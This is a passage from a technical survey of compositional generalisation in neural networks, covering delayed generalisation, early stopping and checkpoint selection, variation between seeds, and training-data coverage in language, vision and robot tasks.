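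Their data describe 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each, 40,000 facts in all. The training set contains every fact as a one-step question, plus two-hop questions built only from 95% of the facts. The other 2,000 facts appear only in isolation, much as "jump" did in SCAN. The validation set consists of new two-hop questions from the 95%, so each fact in them has appeared in other pairings. The compositional test set consists of questions in which both facts come from the isolated 5%.

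An ordinary eight-layer transformer fitted over 99% of the training data after about 14,000 steps. Its validation accuracy had not exceeded 9.2% by then. It later rose to nearly 100%, but this took about 50 times as long as fitting the training data. Accuracy on the compositional test set was still zero after 2 million steps. The validation delay depended on the number of two-hop training questions per fact. This run had 7.2, but with 18, validation accuracy reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting the training data.

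In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of the same design and size, with 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop training questions. They held out 3,000 questions for validation and nearly 2,000 for the compositional test. Their model is a transformer that passes the input through a block of four layers, then feeds the result back into the same block for a fixed number of passes. With a single pass, it is an ordinary four-layer transformer.

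The model with four passes went through three stages. At first only training accuracy rose, and the model had memorised the training data by about epoch 100. Validation accuracy rose next, after a long delay. Accuracy on the compositional test set began to rise only when validation accuracy was nearly perfect. Kohli and colleagues put this last stage at around 10,000 epochs, but also report that the four-pass model converged on the compositional test by about epoch 2,000. The delay was therefore between 20 and 100 times the memorisation period. The two-pass model took about 7,000 epochs to converge. The four-pass model also converged in fewer hours, even though each step requires more computation.

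The single-pass model never reached the third stage. To check whether this was because it had less computation available, Kohli and colleagues also trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes through four layers. This model reached the second stage but stayed at zero on the compositional test. Reaching the third stage therefore depended on reusing the layers, because of where a transformer stores its facts.

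Ordinary transformers do not always stay at zero on the test set. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained one on similar data and plotted separate test curves by which of a question's two facts had appeared only in isolation during training. Accuracy rose when it was the first fact, though later and more slowly than on the validation set, but never rose when it was the second. A test set with equal numbers of both kinds of question would have given a curve that levelled off at about 50%, which looks like partial learning of both. A validation curve can also average over very different cases. When Ye and colleagues removed certain facts from the second position in all training questions but kept them in the first, the model failed on validation questions that used those facts second, while its performance on other questions did not change.

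### The same paths with and without intermediate states

Detkov and Thomson found a similar delay in the artificial world where "left" and "right" undo each other. Networks that saw the intermediate state of each two-move training path stayed at chance on withheld moves, while networks that did not see it succeeded. For a path that starts in state 5, goes left to state 2, and then goes right to state 5, the first group predicts the last state from "5, left, 2, right" and the second from "5, left, right". Both groups also have to predict the state after the first move.

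With the states hidden, a four-layer transformer fitted all the training moves by step 1,200 but did not reach 50% accuracy on the withheld moves until step 16,000. When training ended at step 150,000, its accuracy on the withheld moves was at least 93%.

A plausible explanation for the difference between the two methods is that a network given "2, right" can look up the answer in a memorised table of single moves, so the training loss falls to its minimum without the network learning how moves relate to each other. A network given only "5, left, right" has to combine two moves, and a rule such as "right undoes left" helps with that. The networks also failed on single-move paths, which are the same under both methods. Going from one move to two raised accuracy on withheld moves by 98 percentage points.

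The comparison also holds in richer settings. Detkov and Thomson trained models to predict what an agent would see as it moved around a simulated room, and withheld steps that the geometry of the room determines. With intermediate views shown, accuracy was 50% on steps that undo an earlier one and 51% on steps whose order can be swapped, not much better than the 41% and 44% achieved by shifting the pixels of the current view. With intermediate views hidden, accuracy rose to 83% and 93%.

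They also finetuned pretrained language models on family relationships and similar facts. One version of the data named the intermediate person ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera"), and the other did not ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera"). Models trained on the first version averaged 1% accuracy on withheld facts. Those trained on the second scored 73% on grandparents and 45% on pairs such as predecessor and successor. Part of the 73% may come from a shortcut, since "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" nearly states that Vera is Dana's grandparent. When Detkov and Thomson removed the corresponding paths from an artificial world, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%, still far above chance. The models did not learn from either version to infer "Ines's child is Dana" from "Dana's parent is Ines", probably because a parent can have several children.

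### Late rises without the intended rule

Accuracy on a compositional test can rise late in training even when the model has not learned the rule. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, where they trained transformers with shared layers on two-hop questions. They first reproduced the usual pattern, in which the model fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps and its accuracy on the compositional test stabilised after about a million. They then added training questions in which the isolated facts served as the second step, but none in which they served as the first. Compositional accuracy again rose late, but this time the model did not work out the intermediate entity on the way to its answers. They call this "fake grokking".

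Finetuning both models on 2,000 new facts revealed the difference. The model with the intended mechanism could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a two-hop question but not as the second, so even its near-perfect curve did not reflect a fully general rule. The other model memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. Teaching a model new parts after the curve has risen is therefore a useful additional test.

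In a similar case, Kohli and colleagues trained models on chains of up to 40 facts, and the models seemed to do well on chains of 80. But the last few relations in a chain were often enough to guess the answer, presumably because chains that reach the same entity and then follow the same relations end at the same answer. When the researchers altered parts of the model's internal state, only the end of the chain had much influence on the answer. They rebuilt the dataset so that each relation matches the 200 entities one-to-one. Chains that start at different entities and follow the same relations then never meet, so the last few relations alone leave all 200 answers possible.

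### Curves that rise and fall back

Some held-out curves improve, get worse and then improve again. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) explain in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* how this can happen without noise in the data. In their simplified task, a network has to copy its input. Each training example has only one property switched on, while the test example has all of them on. With two properties, the training examples lie near $(\mu_1, 0)$ and $(0, \mu_2)$, and the test example is $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$.

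The network is a two-layer linear model whose overall effect is to multiply the input by a symmetric matrix $W$. The correct solution has $w_{11} = w_{22} = 1$ and $w_{12} = 0$. If the examples vary very little around their centres, the speed of learning depends on $a_1 = \mu_1^2/2$ and $a_2 = \mu_2^2/2$, and the unwanted entry changes at the rate

$$\dot w_{12} = w_{12}\Bigl[(a_1+a_2) - \tfrac12\, w_{11}(3a_1+a_2) - \tfrac12\, w_{22}(a_1+3a_2)\Bigr].$$

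Suppose the first property has the stronger signal, with $\mu_1 = 2$ and $\mu_2 = 1$, so that $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 0.5$. On the test example, the second output is $2w_{12} + w_{22}$, and it should be 1. All the entries start close to zero and at first grow exponentially, $w_{11}$ at a rate of $2a_1 = 4$, $w_{12}$ at $a_1 + a_2 = 2.5$ and $w_{22}$ at only $2a_2 = 1$. If $w_{12}$ starts out positive, it pushes the second output towards 1 and the test loss falls, but this improvement should come from $w_{22}$ instead. Once $w_{11}$ has reached 1 while $w_{22}$ is still small, the bracket equals $(a_2 - a_1)/2 = -0.75$. Then $w_{12}$ shrinks, the second output drops back and the test loss rises, until $w_{22}$ has grown enough to produce the right output. Yang and colleagues describe the first improvement as an "illusion of generalizing".

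They then looked for the same effect in an image generator trained on big red, big blue and small red circles. When it was prompted for a small blue circle, its outputs first moved towards the correct image, then towards the property with the stronger signal, and finally got both properties right. The loss on this combination fell, rose and fell again. The effect did not occur in one-layer models, and with 64 input dimensions the loss only fell more slowly for a while. Where the effect does occur, an early fall in loss does not show that the model has learned to combine the properties, and the model may still learn to do so after the loss rises.

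Held-out accuracy can also fall very late in training. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) follows a small network trained on images of handwritten digits. Its accuracy on new images rose sharply after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about a million, and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reports the same late fall, which was more severe without weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so it is still unclear how common such collapses are on compositional splits.

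Other curves never settle. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers to turn statements into questions. The correct rule is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, but in all the training questions this was also the first auxiliary, so moving the first auxiliary worked too. The two rules give different answers on the test sentences. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A score of 0% on this test means that the model consistently moves the first auxiliary, not that it has learned nothing.

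Qin and colleagues trained 50 models with different seeds on each dataset and evaluated them every 2,000 steps for 300,000 steps. Training loss and in-distribution accuracy were stable and nearly identical across seeds. On the test sentences, some runs settled at 100% or 0% and others swung back and forth. To measure this, Qin and colleagues average the absolute change in accuracy from one evaluation to the next:

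$$TV = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\bigl|\mathrm{Acc}_t - \mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}\bigr|$$

With 150 evaluations, a run that jumps once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of about 0.007, while one that alternates between 20% and 80% has about 0.6. The stable runs all ended at 100% or 0%, whatever the mixture of training data. If half of the runs end at each extreme, their mean is 50%, which is not the score of any run. Plotting each run separately is therefore better than showing only the mean. Smoothing can also mislead. Kohli and colleagues plot a rolling mean over 100 epochs, which is reasonable for changes that take thousands of epochs but would flatten rapid swings.

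### Telling "not yet" from "never"

A curve that has been flat for a long time may still rise. Detkov and Thomson show this in a world where some withheld moves follow directly from the training data and others require further rounds of inference. With paths of four moves, the transformer reached half of its final accuracy at step 26,000 for one-round cases, 50,000 for two rounds, 102,000 for three and 236,000 for four. Stopping at 150,000 steps, the length of their other experiments, would have shown little of the four-round rise.

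The known delays at least suggest how long to wait:

| | Training data fitted | Later rise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (validation set) | 14,000 steps | nearly perfect at about 700,000 steps | 50 |
| Kohli and colleagues (four passes) | about 100 epochs | 2,000 to 10,000 epochs | 20–100 |
| Detkov and Thomson (left and right) | 1,200 steps | 50% at 16,000 steps | 13 |
| He and colleagues | 100,000 steps | stable after 1 million steps | 10 |

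These figures are only roughly comparable, because some refer to the middle of the rise and others to its end. Still, a run that stops after two or three times as long as the model took to fit the training data provides almost no evidence that the failure is permanent.

Even 2 million training steps may be too few to rule out compositional generalisation. One epoch of the two-hop dataset has 313,600 examples, or about 610 steps with batches of 512. Wang and colleagues still saw no compositional generalisation after 2 million steps, which is about 3,300 epochs. The two-pass model of Kohli and colleagues needed about 7,000 epochs, or 4.3 million steps, to converge. Its curve must have begun to rise before then, but at 2 million steps the model could still have looked like a failure, or at best a partial success.

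It is also unsafe to extrapolate from the speed of earlier progress. In the artificial world, each further round of inference took about twice as long as the one before, up to four rounds. By contrast, when Kohli and colleagues gradually introduced longer chains, their model needed over 1.3 million steps to handle chains of four facts, but then fewer than about 8,000 steps for each additional fact, up to chains of 22.

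A flat curve is much more informative when there is a comparison run on the same data. Detkov and Thomson trained larger networks with the intermediate states shown, in worlds of up to 8,192 states and for up to 300,000 steps. Accuracy on withheld moves never exceeded 0.4%. With the states hidden, the same network reached 97% in the largest world after 150,000 steps. This rules out insufficient data or too small a network as the cause, but does not quite rule out a very long delay. The networks had fitted the training data by step 15,000 at the latest, so the longest run lasted at least 20 times as long as fitting took, less than the 50 times in the two-hop experiment. In a separate experiment, networks trained on single moves still failed after 1.5 million steps, nearly 60 times as long as four-move training took to reach half its final accuracy on the easiest cases.

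The claim that a held-out curve will never rise is even more convincing when the failure has a suggested cause and removing that cause makes the curve rise. Wang and colleagues had suggested that training does not reward an ordinary transformer for storing an isolated fact in its later layers, where the fact is needed for the second step. Kohli and colleagues then let the model reuse its layers, which makes the fact available at both steps, and the curve rose. Together with the eight-layer comparison, this is good evidence that ordinary transformers trained on this dataset fail at the task because of their structure. Changing the data can be an alternative to training for longer. In experiments by He and colleagues, a model with shared layers succeeded within 300,000 training steps when the training set also included questions with the isolated facts in both positions.

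Longer training can also reduce accuracy. Camposampiero and colleagues trained vision models for up to 240 times as many steps as usual, with stronger weight decay, to see whether delayed generalisation would appear. Training accuracy always reached 100%. In the best cases, accuracy on withheld combinations levelled off below 100%, and in the worst cases accuracy fell even on familiar combinations. This happened even though the scoring favoured the models by taking the better of two seeds at each step. They conclude that delayed generalisation is unlikely in compositional tasks. The two-hop results contradict this as a general claim, but these vision models clearly did not fail for lack of training time.

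## Choosing which checkpoint to keep

A long training run produces thousands of slightly different models, but a published accuracy usually comes from only one of them. Experimenters often choose it by early stopping. They evaluate the model on the in-distribution validation set at regular intervals, keep the best checkpoint, and end the run after a set number of evaluations without improvement (the *patience*). This saves computation and guards against ordinary overfitting, where a model fits the training examples more closely while getting worse at new examples of the same kind.

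On compositional datasets, validation accuracy often reaches 100% early and then cannot improve. With an evaluation every 500 steps and a patience of 5, early stopping ends the run 2,500 steps after the first perfect score, and the experimenter keeps the first checkpoint to reach 100%. If accuracy on withheld combinations was still rising at that point, part of the published compositional gap comes from the stopping rule.

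### Early stopping on COGS

Kim and Linzen used this interval and patience for early stopping on COGS, and their Transformer scored 35% on new combinations. Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in the original code, changed nothing else, and got 65%. Early stopping therefore accounted for about half of the original gap in accuracy between ordinary sentences and new combinations.

Csordás and colleagues then trained their own Transformers for 50,000 steps, about 265 epochs, and marked where the original rule would have ended each run. In some cases, the checkpoint that rule would have kept had less than half the compositional accuracy the model eventually reached.

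Further changes raised the score to 81%. They fixed the learning rate, changed how the network scales its word representations relative to its position encodings, and turned off label smoothing, which trains a model to leave a little probability for wrong symbols. The scaling had a large effect on new combinations and none on validation accuracy:

| Scaling of word and position representations | In-distribution validation | Compositional test |
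|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 62% |
| Word representations scaled up | 100% | 78% |
| Position encodings scaled down | 100% | 80% |

Comparing these models on the validation set would have given an experimenter no reason to prefer any of them, so in-distribution validation failed to identify either the best training recipe or the best checkpoint.

COGS has no validation set of withheld combinations, so Csordás and colleagues had to compare recipes on the compositional test set. The 81% may therefore slightly overestimate accuracy on new combinations. The rise from 35% to 65% is cleaner evidence because it came from a single change to existing code.

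Csordás and colleagues report a similar gain from longer training on PCFG, a dataset of instructions for manipulating lists. For example, "reverse" followed by five symbols means writing those symbols in the opposite order. In earlier work, a Transformer trained for 25 epochs scored 72% on new combinations of familiar operations. Csordás and colleagues trained theirs for about 237 epochs and scored 87%, and they attribute the improvement simply to the longer training. But with the earlier work's scaling, their long runs averaged only 75% and varied widely, so the change of scaling probably contributed much of the gain.

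### Why loss and accuracy can rise together

Early stopping can also use validation loss, as Kim and Linzen did. On withheld combinations, the loss can be misleading because a model may get more answers right while its loss rises. Suppose an early checkpoint gets 40% of the test answers right and gives each of them a probability of 0.6. On the other 60%, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and prefers a wrong one. A later checkpoint gets 60% right with a probability of 0.99, but on the rest it gives the right answer only 0.001. The mean losses are

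$$\begin{aligned} L_{\text{early}} &= -0.4\log 0.6 - 0.6\log 0.2 \approx 0.20 + 0.97 = 1.17,\\ L_{\text{late}} &= -0.6\log 0.99 - 0.4\log 0.001 \approx 0.01 + 2.76 = 2.77. \end{aligned}$$

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would keep the early one and give up 20 points of accuracy. The later checkpoint's loss is higher only because the model is more confident. If it had been as unsure as the early one, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, its loss would have been 0.95. Under exact match, a confident mistake lowers the score by the same amount as an unsure one.

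Csordás and colleagues found this pattern on the compositional test sets of COGS and CFQ. To explain it, they divided the test questions in one maximum-divergence split of CFQ into those that the network answered correctly at some point in training and those that it never did. Losses on the first group fell and clustered near zero. Losses on the second group spread out, and some became very high, which raised the total loss. On in-distribution COGS sentences, however, accuracy rose as the loss fell, so a researcher who checks only the in-distribution curves would see no problem with using the loss to choose a checkpoint.

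On PCFG, the test loss fell, rose and fell again, while accuracy rose throughout. This is *epoch-wise double descent*, in which test error or loss improves a second time as training continues. Stopping when the loss first rose would have ended the run while accuracy was still improving. The image generator in the previous section also had a loss that fell, rose and fell again on a withheld combination, but its pictures did get worse for a while. A rise in loss therefore does not show by itself whether the model's outputs are getting worse.

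### Language-model agents

The same problem occurs when large language models are finetuned to act as agents. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores with six types of task. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on expert solutions to the easier types for 50 epochs. Every five epochs, they tested the model on new tasks of those types and on tasks of the types left out of training.

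Validation loss reached its minimum within the first few epochs and then rose steadily. Success on both kinds of task sometimes kept improving until much later, and in several settings the best checkpoints came near the end of the run. ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science tasks, showed the same overall pattern. The curves were uneven, with some late checkpoints doing much worse than their neighbours.

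One likely reason is that the validation loss measures how much probability the model gives to the expert's exact actions, even though a task may have several good solutions. The loss can also rise because the model becomes more confident in its mistakes. In these experiments, a lower loss did not reliably mean greater success even on familiar types of task, whereas on COGS this mismatch appeared only on the new combinations.

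ALFWorld only partly tests composition. Many of the harder tasks combine steps from the easier ones, but some require a kind of action absent from training, such as heating an object. Also, only 61 test tasks are of unseen types. At a success rate of 50%, the sampling error is about 6 points, so a small difference between checkpoints is weak evidence that one is better.

For their main experiments, Ferraz and colleagues trained for a fixed 10 epochs on ALFWorld and 30 on ScienceWorld instead of using the loss to decide when to stop. Ministral 3 8B with ordinary finetuning then solved 98.6% of tasks of familiar types and 34.4% of tasks of unseen types. Avoiding early stopping therefore did not close the gap, although 10 epochs may have been too few, since performance on unseen types often kept improving well after that in the longer runs.

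### Whether to validate on withheld combinations

One remedy is to withhold some combinations for validation and others for the test. Csordás and colleagues recommend that future datasets include both sets, perhaps with harder combinations in the test set. Where this is difficult, they suggest developing a method on some datasets and testing it on others with the same kind of problem. CFQ already includes a validation set of withheld combinations, but Keysers and colleagues argued that researchers should tune their models only on random splits. Their rule has the advantage of imitating the situation of someone who cannot know which new combinations a model will face, but a random split may provide no useful information about those combinations.

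Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, tried an extended validation set. The models read short stories and answered questions such as whether Alice is in the park. Earlier work with similar models had found in-distribution validation unreliable, so Duneau built half of the validation set from the training distribution and the other half from a subset of the test examples. If $A$ is the accuracy on the first half and $B$ the accuracy on the second, the best epoch is the one with the highest

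$$S = \bigl(1 - 2\max(0,\,A-B)\bigr)\,A.$$

The factor of 2 is used because guessing on yes/no questions gives 50% accuracy, so a model that is perfect on familiar stories but can only guess on new ones scores 0. An epoch with $A = 100\%$ and $B = 60\%$ scores 0.20, while one with 85% and 80% scores about 0.77, but selecting by in-distribution accuracy alone would favour the first.

However, this formula can reject a checkpoint that is more accurate on both familiar and withheld stories. A checkpoint with 100% accuracy on familiar stories and 80% on withheld ones scores 0.60, while one with 70% on both scores 0.70, because the formula penalises the gap so heavily. Accuracy on the withheld stories is a safer criterion if the aim is to find the checkpoint that handles them best.

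The size of the validation set also matters. In one set of experiments, Duneau reduced it from 40% to 20% of the available data, and the selected models were generally somewhat worse, probably in part because the estimates became noisier. Some of these runs were also shorter and may have missed good checkpoints, since several of the best in the earlier runs had come from near the end. No selection method can help if none of the checkpoints generalises. One of Duneau's neural networks was no better than guessing on new combinations of familiar words, even with the extended validation set.

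Camposampiero and colleagues compared the two approaches in their vision experiments, using more than 3,600 models trained on pairs of properties. They measured how far the selected checkpoint's test accuracy fell below the best test accuracy in the same run. The average shortfall was 9.26 points with in-distribution validation and 9.97 with withheld combinations. A weighted mixture that relied mainly on in-distribution accuracy gave a shortfall between the two. They therefore used in-distribution validation for their other experiments.

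#### Does saturation explain the disagreement?

Csordás and colleagues object to in-distribution validation because its scores are saturated: when every checkpoint scores 100%, the scores cannot help to choose between them. If that explained the disagreement, in-distribution scores in the vision experiments should have been well below 100%. The averages for ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, are typical:

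| Dataset | In-distribution validation | Withheld validation | Compositional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D (rendered cars) | 95.9% | 68.5% | 52.3% |
| dSprites (flat shapes) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| I-RAVEN (shapes from visual puzzles) | 100% | 79.2% | 37.7% |
| Shapes3D (rendered solids) | 100% | 89.5% | 90.0% |
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 100% | 30.7% | 45.5% |

In-distribution validation was saturated on four of the five datasets, so saturation cannot be the whole explanation. (These are the scores of selected checkpoints, and accuracy may have varied more earlier in the runs.)

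The withheld validation set may have been a poor guide because it consisted of a single combination, which may be much easier or harder than those in the test. On I-RAVEN, DenseNet-201 scored 80.9% on the validation combination and 25.3% on the test, while a Vision Transformer scored 53.3% and 57.9%. Choosing the network with the higher validation score would have meant keeping the one that did worse on the test. On dSprites, nearly all the networks scored close to 0% on the validation combination, which is no more useful for choosing a checkpoint than a score of 100%.

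Models can also get perfect scores on withheld validation data but score much lower on the test set. In another experiment on dSprites, Camposampiero and colleagues trained each model on four properties at once, and some test examples shared only one property with any training example. Every model except the simplest network scored 100% on the validation combination, but their test scores ranged from about 9% to 61%. The validation combination was probably too easy because the training data included examples that differed from it in just one property.

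The two groups also measured different things. On COGS, early stopping ended the run before it produced the better models, while the vision experiments compared ways of choosing a checkpoint from a complete run. When many checkpoints tie at 100%, the choice among them matters. Early stopping keeps the first, but on COGS the last would have been far better. Longer training did not help the vision models in the same way.

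The evidence from vision therefore counts against relying on one withheld combination, but we can infer little from it about a validation set with several combinations of suitable difficulty. The difference of 0.71 points is small compared with the shortfall of over 9 points for both methods. Camposampiero and colleagues think selection methods could be improved.

Some of that shortfall is probably unavoidable, because the highest of many fluctuating scores is partly luck. Suppose a model's test accuracy varies around 50% from one checkpoint to the next, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the variations are independent and normally distributed, the best of 100 checkpoints will score about 57.5% on average, even though none has learned more than the others. The best test score from a run therefore tends to overestimate the model's accuracy on new combinations.

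### Variation between seeds

The choice of random seed can matter as much as the choice of checkpoint. When Csordás and colleagues changed the seed in the original COGS code from 1 to 2, accuracy on new combinations fell to 2.5%, more than five standard deviations below the mean that Kim and Linzen had reported. The result also depended on the type of GPU. Early stopping may have made the problem worse, because stopping slightly earlier can lower accuracy by many points if it is rising steeply. With the improved recipe and a fixed number of steps, the scores were stable across seeds.

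Some runs fail completely. Csordás and colleagues trained an ordinary Transformer five times on school mathematics questions about the digits of numbers, and report a mean in-distribution accuracy of 80% with a standard deviation of 45 points. Four runs at 100% and one at 0% would give these figures.

In another experiment, on CFQ, three of eight runs suddenly dropped to 0% accuracy and never recovered. Csordás and colleagues report this and give the average of the other five, 74%. Counting the failed runs as zeros would lower it to about 46%. They attributed the failures to a learning rate that was too high, and ten further runs with a slightly lower rate all finished normally, with an average of 75%. Leaving out the failed runs was therefore a reasonable way to estimate what the network could do, but it would have been misleading as a description of how well the original training settings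 worked.

The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. If the standard deviation between runs is 6 points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of $6\sqrt{2/5} \approx 3.8$ points, so a new method could easily appear 5 points better by chance. With 12 runs of each method, the standard error falls to about 2.4 points, and a 5-point difference is about twice the standard error.

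### A workable protocol

The following procedure avoids most of these problems:

1. Divide the combinations into three groups, for training, validation and test, and make sure that every part still occurs in training. On a six-by-six grid of colours and shapes, each row and column can have four training cells, one validation cell and one test cell.
2. Make the validation combinations about as hard as the test combinations. They should share similar numbers of properties with the training examples, and programs that compute the same function should stay in one group.
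3. Keep an in-distribution validation set as well, to check that the model still handles familiar combinations.
4. Fix the length of the run in advance, allowing for delayed generalisation, and save checkpoints at regular intervals.
5. In each run, select the checkpoint with the highest exact match on the validation combinations, and use the loss only to break ties.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with several seeds, and use the test combinations only after making all the choices.
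7. For every seed, including failed runs, report the test accuracy of the final checkpoint, the selected one, and the one that in-distribution early stopping would have kept.

The main drawback is that the model cannot train on the validation combinations. On the six-by-six grid, it trains on 24 combinations instead of 30, which may lower its score. Small datasets may have too few combinations to set some aside for validation. In that case, it is better to report the final checkpoint of a fixed-length run than to choose a checkpoint by its test score.

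Reporting all three checkpoints helps explain a poor result. If the final checkpoint does much better than the one from early stopping, as on COGS, early stopping would have ended the run too soon. If the selected checkpoint does much better than the final one, the model learned to handle some new combinations and later lost the ability. If all three do badly and the test curve stayed flat throughout, no other checkpoint would have helped, and the cause lies in the data, the model or the training method.

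## More examples or more combinations

A model that fails on withheld combinations at every checkpoint may need more training data. On a compositional dataset, that can mean more examples of combinations already in training or examples of new combinations. A learning curve plotted against dataset size often mixes the two, because collecting more examples at random tends to add both.

### Drawing the curve both ways

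Eight colours and four shapes give 32 combinations. The table lists the number of images per combination in nine possible training sets:

| Combinations in training | 5,000 images in total | 10,000 images | 15,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 625 | 1,250 | 1,875 |
| 16 | 313 | 625 | 938 |
| 24 | 208 | 417 | 625 |

The number of combinations grows down each column while the total number of images stays fixed, and the number of images grows along each row while the combinations stay the same. The three sets with 625 images per combination differ in both, so comparing them cannot show which change helped. If accuracy on withheld combinations rises down the columns but not along the rows, the model needs more combinations rather than more images.

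The experimenter should choose the test combinations first and keep them out of all nine training sets. Testing on the combinations left out of each training set would shrink the test from 24 combinations to 8 and might change its difficulty. Each run should have the same number of training steps, because with a fixed number of epochs, models trained on the largest sets would get three times as many updates as those trained on the smallest. Each row needs several random choices of combinations, because some choices are more informative than others.

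With programs, the experimenter should also hold constant the share of withheld sequences that have an equivalent in the training set, because a higher share raised accuracy by itself in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*.

### Robot tasks with the same training loss

The robot study that supplied the bound on the compositional gap also measured how the gap changes with coverage. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. Every training set included each object, container and button at least once. All sets had the same total number of demonstrations, so sets with more tasks had fewer demonstrations per task. With 300 demonstrations available per task, the total could be at most 1,200 if the smallest set had four tasks. That would allow at most 75 per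 task for 16 tasks and about 19 for all 64.

The loss measures how well the policy (the network that controls the robot) recovers the demonstrated actions from random noise. For unseen tasks, Wang and colleagues calculated it on 1,000 demonstrations that the policy had not trained on:

| Training tasks | Loss on seen tasks | Loss on unseen tasks | Ratio | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
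| 4 | 0.00648 | 0.03421 | 5.3 | 0.83% |
| 8 | 0.00663 | 0.01548 | 2.3 | 23.93% |
| 16 | 0.00667 | 0.00756 | 1.1 | 82.29% |

The loss on seen tasks hardly differs between the training sets. It is lowest for the set of four tasks, so someone who chose a training set by this loss would pick that one, and the robot would then fail at almost every other task.

To find out which tasks to include in training, Wang and colleagues counted each withheld task's *seen pairs*. A task contains three pairs (object and container, object and button, container and button), and a pair is seen if it occurs in at least one training task. If training consists of the four tasks in which object, container and button all have the same number, 36 of the 60 withheld tasks have one seen pair and 24 have none. Across 55 training sets, success on a withheld task generally rose with its number of seen pairs, even among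 sets of the same size. The effect was strongest for sets of up to 12 tasks.

This suggests choosing tasks so that every pair occurs. There are 48 pairs and each task contains three, so at least 16 tasks are necessary. A Latin square, in which each button colour occurs once in every row and column, shows that 16 are enough:

| | container 1 | container 2 | container 3 | container 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
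| **object A** | red | green | blue | yellow |
| **object B** | green | blue | yellow | red |
| **object C** | blue | yellow | red | green |
| **object D** | yellow | red | green | blue |

Each cell is one training task, and every pair occurs exactly once. A policy trained on a 16-task set of this kind, called an *orthogonal* design, succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at the 48 unseen tasks. A policy trained on all 64 tasks succeeded on 78.6% of attempts overall. When demonstrations were scarce, the orthogonal set outperformed the full set, presumably because each task appeared more often in training. The advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations grew.

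The saving grows with the number of parts. Five parts with four possible values each give 1,024 combinations, but 16 of these can cover every pair of values from different parts. Covering pairs may not be enough for longer tasks, and Wang and colleagues expect that some will need coverage of larger groups.

The 78.2% also comes from a fairly mild test. In this design, every pair of parts in a withheld task already appears in some training task, so the policy only has to handle new triples. A simpler version of the task, with just an object and a container, is a stricter test because every withheld task is itself a new pair. Success levelled off once the policy had trained on about 8 of the 16 tasks, so it could handle new pairs too.

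The evidence from human demonstrations is much weaker. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on 9 of 27 tasks, again covering every pair, with 30 demonstrations of each. It succeeded on 11.67% of attempts at seen tasks and 12.96% at unseen ones. The policy did no worse on unseen tasks, but its success rate on seen tasks was already so low that it had little room to fall.

### When one part depends on another

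In the tasks so far, the right container doesn't depend on the button. Wang and colleagues also tried a task whose parts depend on each other. The robot has to put two objects away in different containers, but the instruction names only the objects and the second container. To place the first object correctly, the policy has to avoid the container it will need for the second, so the important pair is the first object and the second container.

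All the training sets had 12 of the 36 tasks, but they covered 12, 9, 6 or 4 of the 12 important pairs. With fewer pairs, success on unseen tasks fell and the robot put the first object into the forbidden container more often. On the training tasks, however, success rose and the robot made fewer such mistakes, probably because the policy had more demonstrations of each pair. With only four pairs, the robot also became worse at grasping objects in unseen tasks, probably because the first and second objects were then correlated in training. A larger version with 48 tasks gave the same pattern.

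Changing the policy can reduce the need for this coverage. When Wang and colleagues gave a policy only the instruction for its current stage, it did well on unseen combinations of object, container and button, even with sparse training. But in the two-object task, the same restriction led to more mistakes with the forbidden container.

### More pictures or more pairings

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) studied image recognition in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, using grids in which two properties have $n$ values each and every value occurs in $k$ training combinations. With $n=3$ and $k=2$, networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but accuracy dropped by 27% to 95% on the withheld ones. These figures are favourable because Uselis and colleagues chose each checkpoint by its test score. In every dataset, accuracy fell by no more than 17% for at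 least one property, but by far more for others.

They then quadrupled the number of training images without adding combinations, and accuracy on withheld combinations still dropped by 60% to 80%. They conclude that more of the same kind of data is not enough. This may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. With $n=3$ and $k=1$, each colour occurs with only one shape, so the training data don't determine the withheld answers, however many images there are.

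With a fixed number of values, adding combinations (increasing $k$) raised accuracy on withheld combinations. Accuracy was at chance when training covered less than a tenth of the grid, 60% to 80% at moderate coverage, and above 90% on most datasets once coverage passed three quarters. Accuracy also rose when Uselis and colleagues increased the number of values and withheld one combination per value. They kept the training set the same size, but its coverage of the grid grew from two thirds with three values to 90% with ten, so the benefit may not come from the additional values.

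#### When two combinations per value are enough

Uselis and colleagues also prove that two combinations per value can suffice. The condition is that the network's representation of a picture is *linearly factored*, meaning that it is the sum of one vector for the colour and one for the shape. If $r$ is the representation, then

$$r(\text{red triangle}) = r(\text{red circle}) + r(\text{blue triangle}) - r(\text{blue circle}),$$

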